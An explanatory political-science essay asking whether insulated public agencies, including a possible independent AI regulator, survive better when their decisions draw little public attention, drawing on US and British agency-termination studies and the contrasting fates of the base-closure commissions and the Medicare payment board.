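# Issue salience and the survival of insulated agencies: can an independent AI regulator stay out of the political spotlight?

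## The claim: independent bodies last while few people notice them

An independent agency is a public body, such as a central bank, competition authority or electricity regulator, that elected politicians set up and then agree not to direct. They write its task into law and leave individual decisions to its officials, sometimes for decades. Some political scientists hold that this arrangement lasts only while the decisions look technical and few voters notice them, and that it breaks down once a decision becomes visible and leaves someone worse off. This claim matters for proposals to create an independent AI regulator, because its decisions, such as whether to let a company release a new model, might always attract public attention.

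American offshore oil shows the pattern on a small scale. For years federal officials awarded drilling licences with little attention from anyone outside the industry. Then in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and both the spill and the licensing system became front-page news. The licensing rules had mattered just as much before the explosion. Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, recounts that legislators then substantially changed the administrative arrangements to make it less likely that the same companies and officials would resume business as before. However, the licensing office was part of an ordinary government department and had no legal protection from politicians, and it is harder to say whether such protection would have helped.

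### Terms

An *insulated agency* is a public body whose decisions elected politicians cannot easily direct, because of fixed terms, limits on dismissal, its own funding or similar rules. According to *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004), the US Congress has given agency heads fixed terms, written their qualifications into law, exempted some agencies from the president's power to reorganise the government, and let some bypass budget review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Other common devices are a board in place of a single head, terms that expire in different years, and a required balance between the parties.

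Lawyers single out *removal protection*, a rule that lets the president dismiss an agency's head only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. That rule has just lost its force at many American agencies. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. As National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains, the ruling leaves room for removal protection only at agencies that exercise no executive power.

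Adrian Vermeule (2013) argued in *Conventions of Agency Independence* that legal protection is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency to be independent. The statutes of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, give its members no removal protection, yet courts have assumed that they have it. Other agencies have full legal protection but depend thoroughly on lobbies, legislators or the White House. Vermeule attributes this to convention, meaning unwritten norms under which politicians are punished for interfering. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, reached the same conclusion about formal independence, and they count independence from the regulated industry as well as from politicians. Insulation is therefore a matter of degree, and an agency's statute is a poor guide to how insulated it is.

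*Issue salience* is how much attention voters, media and politicians give to an issue or a decision at a given time. Researchers define and measure it in different ways. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term to mean an issue's importance to the average voter relative to other issues. Lavertu points out that most studies of delegation have instead measured the attention of Congress, the president or newspapers, and a congressional committee can care a lot about a subject most voters have never heard of.

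A *technical decision* is one that most people accept as a matter for specialists because it seems to depend on facts and not on who wins and who loses. But nearly every regulatory decision has winners and losers if someone looks for them.

*Survival* means keeping legal existence, powers, leadership and freedom of decision, and a body can lose some of these while keeping others. A legislature can override a single decision, remove a power, or withdraw the budget so that the body exists in law but has no staff. A government can dismiss the leaders and appoint its own people. After March 2025, the FTC kept its name and statute but had only two commissioners left, both Republicans. *Termination*, which covers both abolition and merger into another body, is the most complete of these losses. Officials who fear for their posts can also give way before anyone has threatened them, a loss that outsiders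 may never see.

### The argument, step by step

Koop's *Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* names credibility and expert knowledge as the usual benefits politicians get from handing over decisions. Credibility matters because a government that promises steady electricity tariffs has a reason to break the promise before an election, and investors who know this charge for the risk. The promise is easier to believe if officials who face no election set the tariffs. An older account adds blame avoidance, in which legislators write a vague law so that somebody else has to make the unpopular choice. Lavertu finds no systematic evidence that legislative conflict in general produces vaguer laws, so expertise and credibility are the main reasons to delegate.

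Taking a decision back then requires effort and puts a politician's reputation at risk. A minister who wants to overrule a regulator needs staff who understand the file. Aziz Huq observes in *Removal as Political Question* that presidents often cannot see what an official is doing, so even a credible threat of dismissal may not produce the decision they want. Vermeule illustrates the risk to reputation with American federal prosecutors, who have no removal protection. When President George W. Bush dismissed several of them, he was still fiercely criticized for compromising their independence.

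While voters pay no attention, a government has little to gain from overriding an independent body. Culpepper argues in a later article that voters can influence a government only when it believes they are watching. A minister who spends a month reversing an obscure ruling on accounting standards will win no votes for it.

Visibility changes politicians' incentives, especially when the people a decision hurts know that it hurt them. They complain, a newspaper or an opposition party takes up the complaint, and a politician who attacks the body is then defending them. Lavertu describes a near-consensus among scholars that elected officials intervene more in administration when they think an issue is important. For example, Ringquist, Worsham and Eisner (2003), in *Salience, complexity, and the legislative direction of regulatory bureaucracies*, found that salience and technical complexity predicted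 when Congress would pass laws directing four federal regulators.

The last step is that an independent body has no voters of its own. Unlike a trade union, which has members, or a legislator, who has constituents, a regulator has only staff, a statute and a reputation among specialists. The good it does is mostly invisible, such as preventing a bank failure or keeping a harmful drug off the market, so the people who benefit do not know it, while those who lose usually know quite precisely what they lost.

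The argument seems to depend most on this step. Attention raises the reward for attacking a body, but it can also raise the risk to the attacker, because an attack on a well-known body makes news. If the body has admirers among the people watching, visibility protects it. For the claim to hold in general, the reward has to grow faster than the risk as attention rises, which the logic does not guarantee. The argument also leaves out attackers who do not need votes. A firm that has lost a case, or a president who wants loyal people in every post, may go after a body that the public has never heard of. The FTC dismissals look more like this than like backlash, since the letters cited no decision and said only that the commissioners' service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities".

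### Salience, stakes, secrecy and dispute

An issue can have high stakes without being salient to the public. Rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, affect who keeps a job and what deals unions can strike with employers, but the public rarely follows them. Before 2008, bank regulators made decisions with enormous consequences that few people other than bankers followed.

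Low salience is also different from secrecy. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis, and one financial lobbyist estimated, in a newspaper report that Lavertu cites, that the law fixed no more than a quarter of the details and left the rest to regulators. Nobody hid this work, and American agencies normally publish their draft rules and invite comments, but few people were following it. A lobbyist for AARP, which represents older Americans, expected consumer groups to lose the advantage that public outrage had given them in Congress. Conversely, a secret can become highly salient once somebody reveals that it exists.

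Disputes among specialists do not count as salience either. Culpepper calls disagreement within the business community "low-voltage conflict," which quiet institutions routinely settle. Economists can argue over a capital ratio for years without changing how people vote.

Complexity does not guarantee that a regulator will be left alone, either. William Gormley sorted regulatory politics into four patterns by salience and complexity. Complex subjects that few people follow produce what he called board room politics, in which regulators and firms settle matters between them. Complex subjects that many people follow produce operating room politics, in which specialists still do the work but politicians and the public watch them. Regulators in operating room politics may be as expert as those in board room politics, but they face much more outside attention.

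Scholars disagree about how quiet issues become noisy. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, hold that no issue is inherently quiet or noisy, and that scandals, crises and organised losers can push even technical issues into view, though less often than others. Their most striking example is British membership of the European Union, which only 13 per cent of adults listed among their top three election concerns in a March 2014 poll, but which came to dominate British politics soon after the 2015 election. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, accepts that attention varies with circumstances but argues that some subjects, such as income tax and immigration, are characteristically salient almost everywhere. For an agency's designers, Morgan and Ibsen's view implies that careful handling may keep a subject quiet for a long time, though it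 could still become noisy, while Culpepper's implies that some subjects cannot be kept quiet however carefully they are handled.

### Quiet politics and its price

Culpepper developed these ideas in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, a comparison of takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In all four countries, the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against serious political opposition. He used *quiet politics* to mean bargaining over issues that most voters ignore. Managers do well in such bargaining because they have lobbyists, because legislators and journalists defer to their expertise, and because they sit on the committees that draft the rules.

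*Quiet politics*, a review of Culpepper's book, describes the Peters Committee, which the Dutch set up in 1997 to write a voluntary code of corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and the unions had no seat. Dutch companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. Finance scholars treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper sees it as a success for the managers who dominated it, because they kept their takeover defences, which were their first priority.

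By contrast, business lost on executive pay in Switzerland. Morgan and Ibsen write that the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and the public learned what its managers had earned. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006, and it passed in March 2013 with 67.9 per cent of the vote, despite opposition from business. Culpepper (2010) summarizes the finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the closing chapter of his book: "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

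Business sometimes wins even when the public is paying attention. Morgan and Ibsen cite German banks that campaigned loudly for looser European capital requirements and got them, after persuading smaller firms and unions that credit for small companies was at risk. So the relationship is a tendency, and it probably depends on whether business can find allies whom voters like better.

Culpepper was writing about the influence of firms, not the lifespan of agencies, so applying his argument to agency survival is an inference, though a fairly safe one. When politicians ignore a regulator, so does nearly everyone else except the firms it regulates, which have every reason to attend each meeting. An agency can therefore protect itself from ministers by growing close to industry. By the definition above, such an agency has survived, since it has its powers, its leaders and its legal existence,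 but it may have stopped doing what its founders wanted. Deborah Mabbett, in *In Defence of Quiet Politics*, thinks this worry is overdone. She argues that plenty of useful policy work bores the public without favouring the rich. Her example, housing for older people in Britain, fits her case a little awkwardly, because more than a decade of quiet, uncontroversial work on it produced reports and a taskforce but no action.

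Independent bodies may also find it harder to avoid public attention now than when Culpepper did his research. Avoiding it depends on deference to experts, and he now thinks that populist parties have weakened this deference by setting "the people" against an elite that plainly includes regulators.

### What would count against the claim

Two kinds of case would embarrass the claim. One is a body that stays in the headlines for years, makes decisions that hurt people, and keeps its independence. The other is a body that almost nobody has heard of and that politicians close anyway. Crossing salience with outcome gives four combinations:

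| | Survived | Lost its existence, powers, leaders or independence |
|---|---|---|
| **Low salience** | As the claim predicts: the Sentencing Council for England and Wales before 2025 | Against the claim: the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1995; several small US agencies in 2025 |
| **High salience** | Against the claim: the US Federal Reserve | As the claim predicts: the US Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s; the Sentencing Council in 2025, which lost one decision |

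Studying only regulators wrecked by scandal would always confirm the claim, so the test cases have to come from all four boxes. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Sentencing Council are especially useful because each moved from low salience to high, so we can compare the same body under both conditions. Two other American schemes, one for closing military bases and one for restraining payments under Medicare (the public health insurance for older people), shared a *fast-track procedure*, under which a body's proposal takes effect unless the legislature acts against it within a fixed time. The two schemes had opposite outcomes, so the procedure alone cannot explain either.

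Cases are harder to classify than the table suggests, because an attack itself makes news. A body that looks salient when it is abolished may have been obscure until politicians attacked it, so only the attention it received before the attack counts. Insulated agencies are also not a random sample of public bodies. Lavertu links insulating designs to the subjects that Americans most often call the country's biggest problem, so many of these agencies work on salient issues from the start. Who notices a body may also matter as much as how much attention it gets. In *Mass administrative reorganization, media attention, and the paradox of information*, Bertelli and Sinclair (2015) found that a British government's mass review of public bodies was less likely to terminate those prominent in newspapers popular with the government's core supporters.

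## What studies of many agencies show

Studies that follow several hundred public bodies at once are a better starting point than individual examples, because they include obscure bodies. Individual examples also conflict, since scandals have destroyed some agencies while others have come through worse ones unharmed. Political scientists have done these larger studies for the United States and Britain. They know fairly well when agencies closed and how politicians set them up, but much less about how many people were paying attention.

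Federal agencies close more often than early research suggested. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of federal agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 found that only 27 of 421 had closed, but it missed agencies that both opened and closed between those years. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) used the United States Government Manual, a federal directory, to trace agencies that opened from 1946 onwards, excluding advisory bodies and research institutions. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 had closed, or 59 per cent. The abstract gives 62 per cent, but Lewis reported 59 per cent two years later for nearly the same agencies.

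Lewis defines closure broadly, counting an agency as terminated if it vanishes along with its work, or if its name, location and functions all change. The work usually carries on somewhere else. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do what was left of the job. Agencies can also close without anyone being angry at them. Four narcotics agencies disappeared when the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration because it wanted more drug policing. Conversely, an agency that loses its leaders and its independence but keeps its name counts as a survivor. So these figures measure termination, and reflect little of the other ways an agency can fail to survive.

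### Hazard and censoring

Researchers analyse such data with *survival analysis*, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. The central quantity is the *hazard*, the chance that an agency closes at a given age if it has lasted until then:

hazard at age t = (agencies that close at age t) ÷ (agencies still open when they reach age t)

If a government opens 100 agencies and closes 10 in the first year and 9 in the second, the hazard is 10 per cent in both years, because only 90 agencies were still open when the second year began.

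About four in ten of Lewis's agencies were still open at the end of 1997, so their full lifespans were unknown. Statisticians call such lifespans *censored*. Dropping these agencies would make agencies look shorter-lived than they are, because the durable ones are the most likely to still be open. Survival models keep them and use only what is known, for instance that an agency created in 1990 and still open had lasted at least seven years. Lewis does this by giving each agency one observation for each year it was open. The Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in 1972 and closed in 1995, accounts for 23 of his 6,550 observations.

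To compare agencies with different traits, Lewis uses the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline risk that all agencies of the same age share, and each x is a trait, such as whether Congress created the agency by statute. The model makes no assumption about how the baseline changes with age. It estimates β for each trait, and exp(β) is the *hazard ratio*. A ratio of 2 means twice the risk of closure in any given year, and a ratio of 0.5 means half.

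The method assumes that every agency still operating when the data ended will eventually close, and some may not. Lewis tested how much this assumption mattered by assuming instead that the surviving agencies lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects of agencies' fixed traits shrank but remained statistically significant.

### Elections, failures and the wait for evidence

Elections strongly affect whether agencies survive. Lewis finds that an agency's hazard of termination rises by about 67 per cent when the president comes from a different party from the one who held office at its founding. The hazard is about twice as high when one party holds both Congress and the White House as it is under divided government. Lewis estimates the largest increase, 236 per cent, for agencies that were founded when one party controlled both and that later face a government controlled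 entirely by the other party.

An agency can be closed without voters knowing that it exists. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research office in the Department of Agriculture, made cotton price forecasts that some members of Congress disliked. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation had always opposed the office, and one of the office's community surveys in Mississippi had offended Southern conservatives over race. When the Eisenhower administration came in, the new agriculture secretary closed the office and divided its work between two other services. Few voters can have been following work as technical as cotton price forecasting, but a small number of organised opponents was enough to end the office once their side held power.

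Elections explain when an agency's enemies get a chance to close it, but not why new agencies so often survive their first few years. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, explain this survival by what politicians know. Agencies seldom make the news, and when they do the news is usually bad. One failure could be bad luck, and closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, since the government has to pay off staff, placate the agency's clients and find a replacement that may be no better. A sensible politician therefore waits for more evidence before closing one.

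In their model, failures and acts of disloyalty arrive at random, at a rate that the politician cannot see. A bad agency has a higher rate than a good one, but over two or three years both may have a clean record. The politician keeps a running score:

S(t) = Z(t) − kt

Z(t) is the damage the agency has done by age t, and kt is the damage an average agency would have done by then. The politician closes the agency when S(t) passes a threshold that depends on the cost of closure. A new agency is fairly safe, because even a bad one needs time to build up a record of damage. The risk of closure rises as records lengthen, then falls once the worst agencies have gone.

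The American data fit this pattern better than the older view that agencies are most at risk when they open and grow steadily safer. The age of greatest risk is less certain, since Carpenter and Lewis put it at five years in their abstract and at twelve in their conclusion. They also find that agencies close less often when the budget deficit is large, contrary to what politicians usually say about cutting waste. This is presumably because a government short of money can't afford the upfront costs of closing them.

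In this account, visibility matters because it shows politicians that an agency is failing. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised mortgage lenders called savings and loan associations, closed in 1989 after a highly publicised crisis among those lenders. By the same logic, an agency that is often in the news but does its work well should have little to fear. This is a milder claim than the earlier one, that a decision only has to be visible and hurt somebody to put an agency at risk. However, Carpenter and Lewis did not measure news coverage, and they acknowledge that the same curve would appear if the coalition that founded an agency fell apart after a few years and the agency later found new supporters.

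### Whether insulated agencies last longer

In 2002 Lewis left open whether insulation helps. He took up the question in a second article. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, recorded whether each agency had any of five protections against the president. One of them, exemption from the president's power to reorganise the government, is almost useless as evidence, because only one of the exempt agencies ever closed. The other four look like this:

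| Protection | Share of agencies | Multiplies typical lifespan by | Chance of lasting fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute, not by executive order | 42% | 1.6 | 20 to 30 points higher |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 9% | 4.1 | about 60%, against 20% |
| Fixed terms for its heads | 14% | 1.5 | about 35%, against 25% |
| Limit on members from one party | 5% | 3.2 | more than twice as likely |

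The last column comes from Lewis's text, and the multipliers follow from his coefficients. He modelled the logarithm of lifespan, so a coefficient of 0.43 for fixed terms means that they multiply an agency's lifespan by exp(0.43), or about 1.5, all else being equal.

Lewis's estimates imply a median life of about 16 years for an ordinary bureau that Congress creates by statute, and about 38 years for a commission created the same way with fixed terms and a party limit. Without the party limit, the commission's median life falls to about 12 years. That is shorter than the bureau's because, in his estimates, being run by a commission halves an agency's life. He suggests that commissions are easier targets because critics have long called them slow and inefficient.

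All these numbers have wide margins of error. Of the five protections, only fixed terms, the closest to a limit on dismissal, fail a conventional two-sided significance test. The result for the party limit is statistically stronger but is based on 23 agencies. The figure for exemption from budget review is probably too high, because Lewis knew which agencies had the exemption but not when they got it. Some got it after they opened, and agencies that live longer have more time to get it.

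Lewis's explanation is about policy more than legal obstacles. The White House's political position can change a lot in one election, while the middle of Congress moves slowly. An agency under the president's control moves with the White House, sometimes to positions Congress dislikes, and presidents are more tempted to push it toward them when Congress isn't paying attention. An agency outside the president's control stays closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it.

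Lewis assumes this closeness to Congress without demonstrating it, since no measure of policy covers several hundred agencies. His indirect argument is that fixed terms and party limits do not make an agency legally harder to abolish, so if agencies with these features last longer, something about their policies must be responsible. That is reasonable, but one of the two features has the weakest statistical support in his table and the other applies to very few agencies.

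If Lewis is right, insulated agencies in the United States last because they suit the legislators who could abolish them, and inattention has little to do with it. These agencies are insulated from the president but not from Congress. As a senator in 1938, Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the waterways because "transportation should be no political football". But as president he complained that transport policy had become fragmented and unresponsive, and supported a single department that would answer to him.

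### Britain, where closing a body is easier

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually close any public body it wants to, because there is no separate president and the second chamber is weak. In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) tested the expectation that each new government would therefore close bodies its predecessor had created. They studied 723 bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, and recorded 420 closures. No official list of closures existed, so they compared successive editions of government directories and counted a body as closed if it was missing from two consecutive editions, unless parliamentary records or newspapers showed otherwise.

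Greasley and Hanretty sorted the bodies by the main reason for keeping ministers at a distance. Some were regulators, which let a government make believable promises to investors. Some, such as the Arts Council, which hands out grants, existed to make decisions look fair. Others supplied expert advice, and the rest represented groups such as consumers. The sorting involved judgement. Working separately, the two researchers agreed on 76 per cent of cases, and they settled the rest by discussion.

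Regulators faced about half the yearly risk of the representative bodies, with statistical uncertainty running from roughly a third to three-quarters. This supports the idea that ministers hesitate to close a body whose promises matter to investors. Expert bodies' risk was only about a quarter below that of the representative bodies, and the difference narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. The claim about technical decisions would suggest a larger difference, because scientific advisers should be among the safest bodies if technical work alone protects them.

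Surprisingly, bodies were no more likely to close when the government in power was politically far from the one that had created them. The hazard ratio was 1.001, where 1 means no effect. Right-wing governments did, however, close more bodies than left-wing ones at ordinary levels of public debt. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that British governments may not build their preferences into new bodies as American ones do, or that the parties may avoid closing each other's bodies for fear of retaliation. They also suggest that bodies may adapt to each new government enough to avoid being closed, in which case some of the survivors would have given up some of their independence.

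*Democratic Accountability and the Politics of Mass Administrative Reorganization* (2018) treats a reorganisation as several linked choices about a body's independence, its organisation and who does its work, each with its own political drawbacks. Bertelli and Sinclair, whose study of the British review of public bodies came up earlier, think the focus on survival hides political influences. When they looked only at whether bodies survived, all influence of party conflict and policy disagreement disappeared from the results. This might explain the missing party effect in Greasley and Hanretty's data, though their 723 bodies cover a different period and a wider range.

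An agency can survive and still lose some of its responsibilities, as the Food Standards Agency did. The Labour government created it in 2000 after a decade of alarm about salmonella in eggs and disease in cattle. It soon annoyed ministers by declining to support their claims about the health benefits of organic food. After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the new government was considering abolishing it. The agency stayed open but lost its responsibility for food labelling, where it had argued against the interests of retailers, and for checking that food was what the label said. Then investigators found horse meat in ready meals sold as beef. The public alarm embarrassed the politicians who had weakened the agency, and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

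By contrast, few people would have noticed the end of the Apple and Pear Research Council, which fruit growers funded through a levy. The industry shrank, a review in 2002 criticised the council's performance, and the government closed it the next year and gave its work to another council. Low salience did not protect the council, but it would be odd to call its closure backlash.

### What media attention does

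Unlike the studies discussed so far, *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) measured attention across its whole set of agencies. It followed Britain's executive agencies, which carry out government services such as issuing licences, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when media attention was heavy. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the government budget had some protection from closure.

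This fits the first half of the argument about backlash, since a minister who wants to make a mark gains little by closing an agency nobody has heard of. It fits Carpenter and Lewis less well. If attention worked by exposing failure, poor performers should have closed more often. Perhaps the targets measured the wrong things, and ministers learn something from a scandal that they can't learn from an annual score. Or perhaps attention mainly makes closing an agency more valuable as a gesture.

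This result is the clearest evidence that attention shortens agencies' lives, but it is hard to apply to insulated bodies because it comes from executive agencies. These exist to deliver services efficiently under ministers, and have little of the independence at issue here. Greasley and Hanretty left them out of their own study for that reason.

Bertelli and Sinclair did study independent bodies. Besides finding that bodies were safer when the newspapers of the government's core supporters covered them, they examined total media coverage. An ordinary probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates how much each trait raises or lowers the probability of closure. They added a version that also lets the unexplained part of the decision vary with media coverage. They argue that a high profile can disrupt a government's routine monitoring of its agencies, which makes decisions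 about closure harder to explain. On this view, heavy coverage need not make closure more or less likely, and may only make a body's fate less predictable. A designer who wanted an agency to last would still have reason to avoid heavy coverage, but because of uncertainty rather than a known danger. The study also covers only one reorganisation by one government, which was reviewing a very large number of bodies at once, so ministers may have had less time than usual to consider each one.

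Closing an agency can itself attract attention. In *Media attention and the demise of agency independence*, Bertelli, Sinclair and Haram Lee suggest that an agency with few allies and a weak reputation may fade from view once it has closed, while one with strong allies may get more coverage after its closure than before, causing the government political damage. A minister who expects such damage has a reason to leave a well-connected agency alone, even if its decisions are unpopular.

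In their comparison of drug regulators in France, Japan and the United Kingdom, Onoda and Benoît argue that firms sometimes raise the salience of an issue on purpose, and that more insulated agencies are then more vulnerable. This differs from the usual view that firms prefer to bargain out of public sight. A firm that has already lost in quiet bargaining has less reason to avoid attention, and a regulator that is independent of ministers may have no minister who feels obliged to defend it. A comparison of three countries and one industry cannot show how common this is, but it covers insulation and salience together, which the large datasets mostly don't.

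### Politicians choose which bodies to insulate

Ideally, a researcher would measure the effect of insulation by randomly choosing which new agencies to insulate. In practice, politicians decide which agencies to insulate, and their reasons may also affect how long the agencies last.

Lewis's figures could be biased in either direction. Legislators who protect an agency probably care about it, and they or their allies may go on defending it for years. In that case, insulated agencies last longer partly because they have stronger political support, and the figures exaggerate the effect of the legal protections. But Congress protects agencies mostly when it distrusts the current president or expects to distrust a later one. Such agencies start with powerful opponents, so the figures may understate the effect of the protections.

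Lewis knew about the problem and used several controls to address it. He controlled for whether an agency was a regulator, since regulation may attract both independent commissions and durable support. Regulators had about a 48 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, against 25 per cent for other agencies. He also controlled for divided government at the time of founding and, in other versions of the analysis, for the distance between president and House, the size of the majority and the year of founding. His conclusions held up. But most of these controls measure political conditions at the time of founding, so two agencies that opened in the same month get the same values even if one had a strong lobby behind it and the other had no support. Lewis says the ideal measure would be how much support an agency has from its clientele, but he did not have one.

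Salience creates a similar problem. As described earlier, Lavertu found evidence that Congress tends to use insulating designs for subjects the public worries about. Koop's 2011 study of 103 Dutch agencies found that those dealing with salient issues had stricter rules making them accountable to politicians. The two findings are compatible, because a law can forbid ministers to direct an agency and still require it to report to them often. But if salience affects both how politicians design an agency and whether they later attack it, researchers cannot isolate the effect of the design without accounting for salience. They would need to measure attention to each agency from its founding and over several decades, as well as its legal protection. Neither Lewis nor Greasley and Hanretty had such a measure of attention.

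The American estimates are also dated. They stop in 1997, when nearly everyone assumed that Congress could stop a president from dismissing the members of an independent commission. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling ended that protection for most such bodies. Repealing a statute still takes another statute, and exemption from budget review does not depend on who can be dismissed. The party limit is more vulnerable because it only caps the number of members from one party, so a president who can dismiss the other party's members can leave their seats empty. Even under the old rules, according to a study that Lewis cites, presidents needed only about two years to win control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments alone. In Lewis's estimates, the party limit added more years to a commission's life than any other part of its design, but it would probably add fewer for a commission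 created today.

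## Medicare payments and military bases: one procedure, two fates

Comparing two bodies with the same design is a useful check on the statistics, because something other than design probably explains their different fates. In five rounds between 1988 and 2005, independent commissions decided which American military bases to close. In 2010 Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain Medicare spending. Both used a fast-track procedure. The commissions closed or shrank hundreds of bases after public hearings. The board never had any members, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

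### How a fast-track procedure works

A bill normally becomes law in the United States only if both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto, so opponents need to stop it at only one stage. Under a fast-track procedure, an outside body's proposal takes effect unless Congress stops it by a deadline. Opponents then have to win both chambers and probably override a veto, while other members can let the deadline pass without voting for anything painful.

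Congress adopted this method for military bases after making closures almost impossible by any other means. The Defense Department had closed many Second World War bases in the 1960s and 1970s, but in 1977 Congress began to require long studies before any major closure, and opponents could challenge those studies in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's history *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, this effectively stopped the department from closing any domestic base of significant size. By 1988 enough members wanted to end the deadlock that the defense secretary and the armed services committees of both chambers agreed to try an independent commission.

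The procedure changed a little between rounds but kept the same main steps. The defense secretary draws up a list of bases to close or to *realign*, which means moving units and jobs between them. The commission reviews the list for about four months, holding open hearings, visiting bases and publishing its data, and it can add or remove bases. The president then accepts the whole list or sends it back, and if he forwards nothing to Congress by the deadline, the round ends. If he forwards a list, Congress has 45 days to reject all of it. If Congress does not, the Defense Department must start the closures within two years and finish within six.

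Base closures succeed largely because Congress must judge the list as a whole. If members could vote on each base separately, they could trade votes to protect each other's bases, and few bases would close. Instead, a senator can save a local base only by persuading colleagues to save every base on the list. Most colleagues have less to lose, and some represent places that will gain units from the bases that close.

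The Medicare scheme started from a forecast. Each year the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare had to compare two numbers:

g = projected growth in Medicare spending per person, averaged over five years

T = the target growth rate

Through 2017, T was the average of general inflation and medical price inflation. From 2018, it was growth in national income per person plus one percentage point. If g was no higher than T, nothing more happened that year. If g exceeded T, the actuary set a savings figure, the board had to write a proposal that met it, and the health secretary had to carry out the proposal on 15 August unless Congress had intervened. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017) adds that if the board produced nothing, the health secretary had to write the cuts.

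| | Base-closure commissions | Payment board |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | A law authorising a round | A forecast above the target, checked every year |
| Who writes the proposal | Defense secretary, then the commission | The board, or the health secretary if the board fails |
| What Congress can do | Reject the whole list | Change the cuts, if the savings stay at least as large |
| If Congress does nothing | Closures go ahead | Cuts go ahead |
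| How long the body lasts | Until its work is done | Permanent |

Congress could therefore reject the whole list of base closures but could not edit it. It could edit the Medicare cuts but could not easily refuse them, because considering smaller savings required 60 votes in the Senate. Analysts at the Mercatus Center, a pro-market research group, complained that the timetable was so tight that Congress would almost never override the board. Brookings' *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011) defended this as intentional and compared the scheme to the Federal Reserve, to which Congress had given up a power it knew it would be tempted to misuse.

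But the restriction was weaker than it looked, because each chamber of Congress controls its own rules, even those written into a statute. On the opening day of the 2013, 2015 and 2017 Congresses, the House of Representatives voted to suspend the board's special procedures, which it could do without the Senate or the president. The health secretary would still have had to carry out any cuts, but the House no longer had to follow the limits on how it could respond.

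### Eight years without a member

The president would nominate the board's 15 full-time members and the Senate would confirm them, for no more than two consecutive six-year terms. The president had to consult the leaders of both parties in each chamber about three seats apiece. People who provided or managed Medicare services could not form a majority. Oberlander (2017) recalls in *Technocratic Dreams, Political Realities* that some analysts hailed the board as a major innovation in controlling health costs.

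The law prohibited the board from rationing care, raising premiums or patients' share of costs, restricting benefits, or changing who qualified for Medicare. The board could mainly change what Medicare paid doctors, private insurers, drug plans and others, and the law protected some of those payments for several years. Congress's budget office expected the board to save $15.5 billion between 2015 and 2019, out of $3.9 trillion in spending. That is about 0.4 per cent, or $60 a year for each person on Medicare.

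The phrase "death panel", which did most to make the board notorious, was older than the board. Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president the year before, used it in August 2009, when she claimed that the Democrats' health bill would make her parents or her baby with Down syndrome appear before officials who would decide whether they deserved care. The fact-checkers at PolitiFact found that the bill created no such panel. On 22 December, three months before the bill became law, Palin applied the phrase to the proposed Medicare board. Media Matters (2009), a liberal group that monitors conservative media, quoted her as writing that this sort of rationing "is precisely what I meant when I used that metaphor".

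Her post also attacked the procedural hurdle that would protect the board from later change. The board's insulation became part of the case against it, since voters who already suspected its purpose could ask why Congress wanted to make it so hard to stop. Critics with no interest in death panels raised a more serious version of the same point. Scott Gottlieb, a physician who later ran the Food and Drug Administration, argued that decisions about prices need close public scrutiny because they affect patients' access to care.

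The charge took time to reach most voters. More than a year after Palin's post, Mother Jones' *It’s Alive! GOPers Resurrect “Death Panels”* (2011) still called the board a "little-known provision". The House had just voted to repeal the entire health law, the Senate was unlikely to follow, and Republicans had started to attack individual parts of it instead. In a presidential debate in October 2012, Mitt Romney said that an "unelected board" would decide what treatment people ought to have. Politico rated this false, as Media Matters noted. In January 2013, according to The Health Care Blog's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2013), almost half of Americans still believed that the law created a death panel, although many of them had probably never heard of the board by name.

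Opponents generated this attention. The board had no members, staff decisions or proposals to report, and Medicare's costs were growing too slowly to suggest that it would soon be needed. *The Critics Are Wrong About IPAB*, a defence of the board on The Health Care Blog, noted that costs had risen by only 2.7 per cent so far that fiscal year, while opposition to the board kept mounting.

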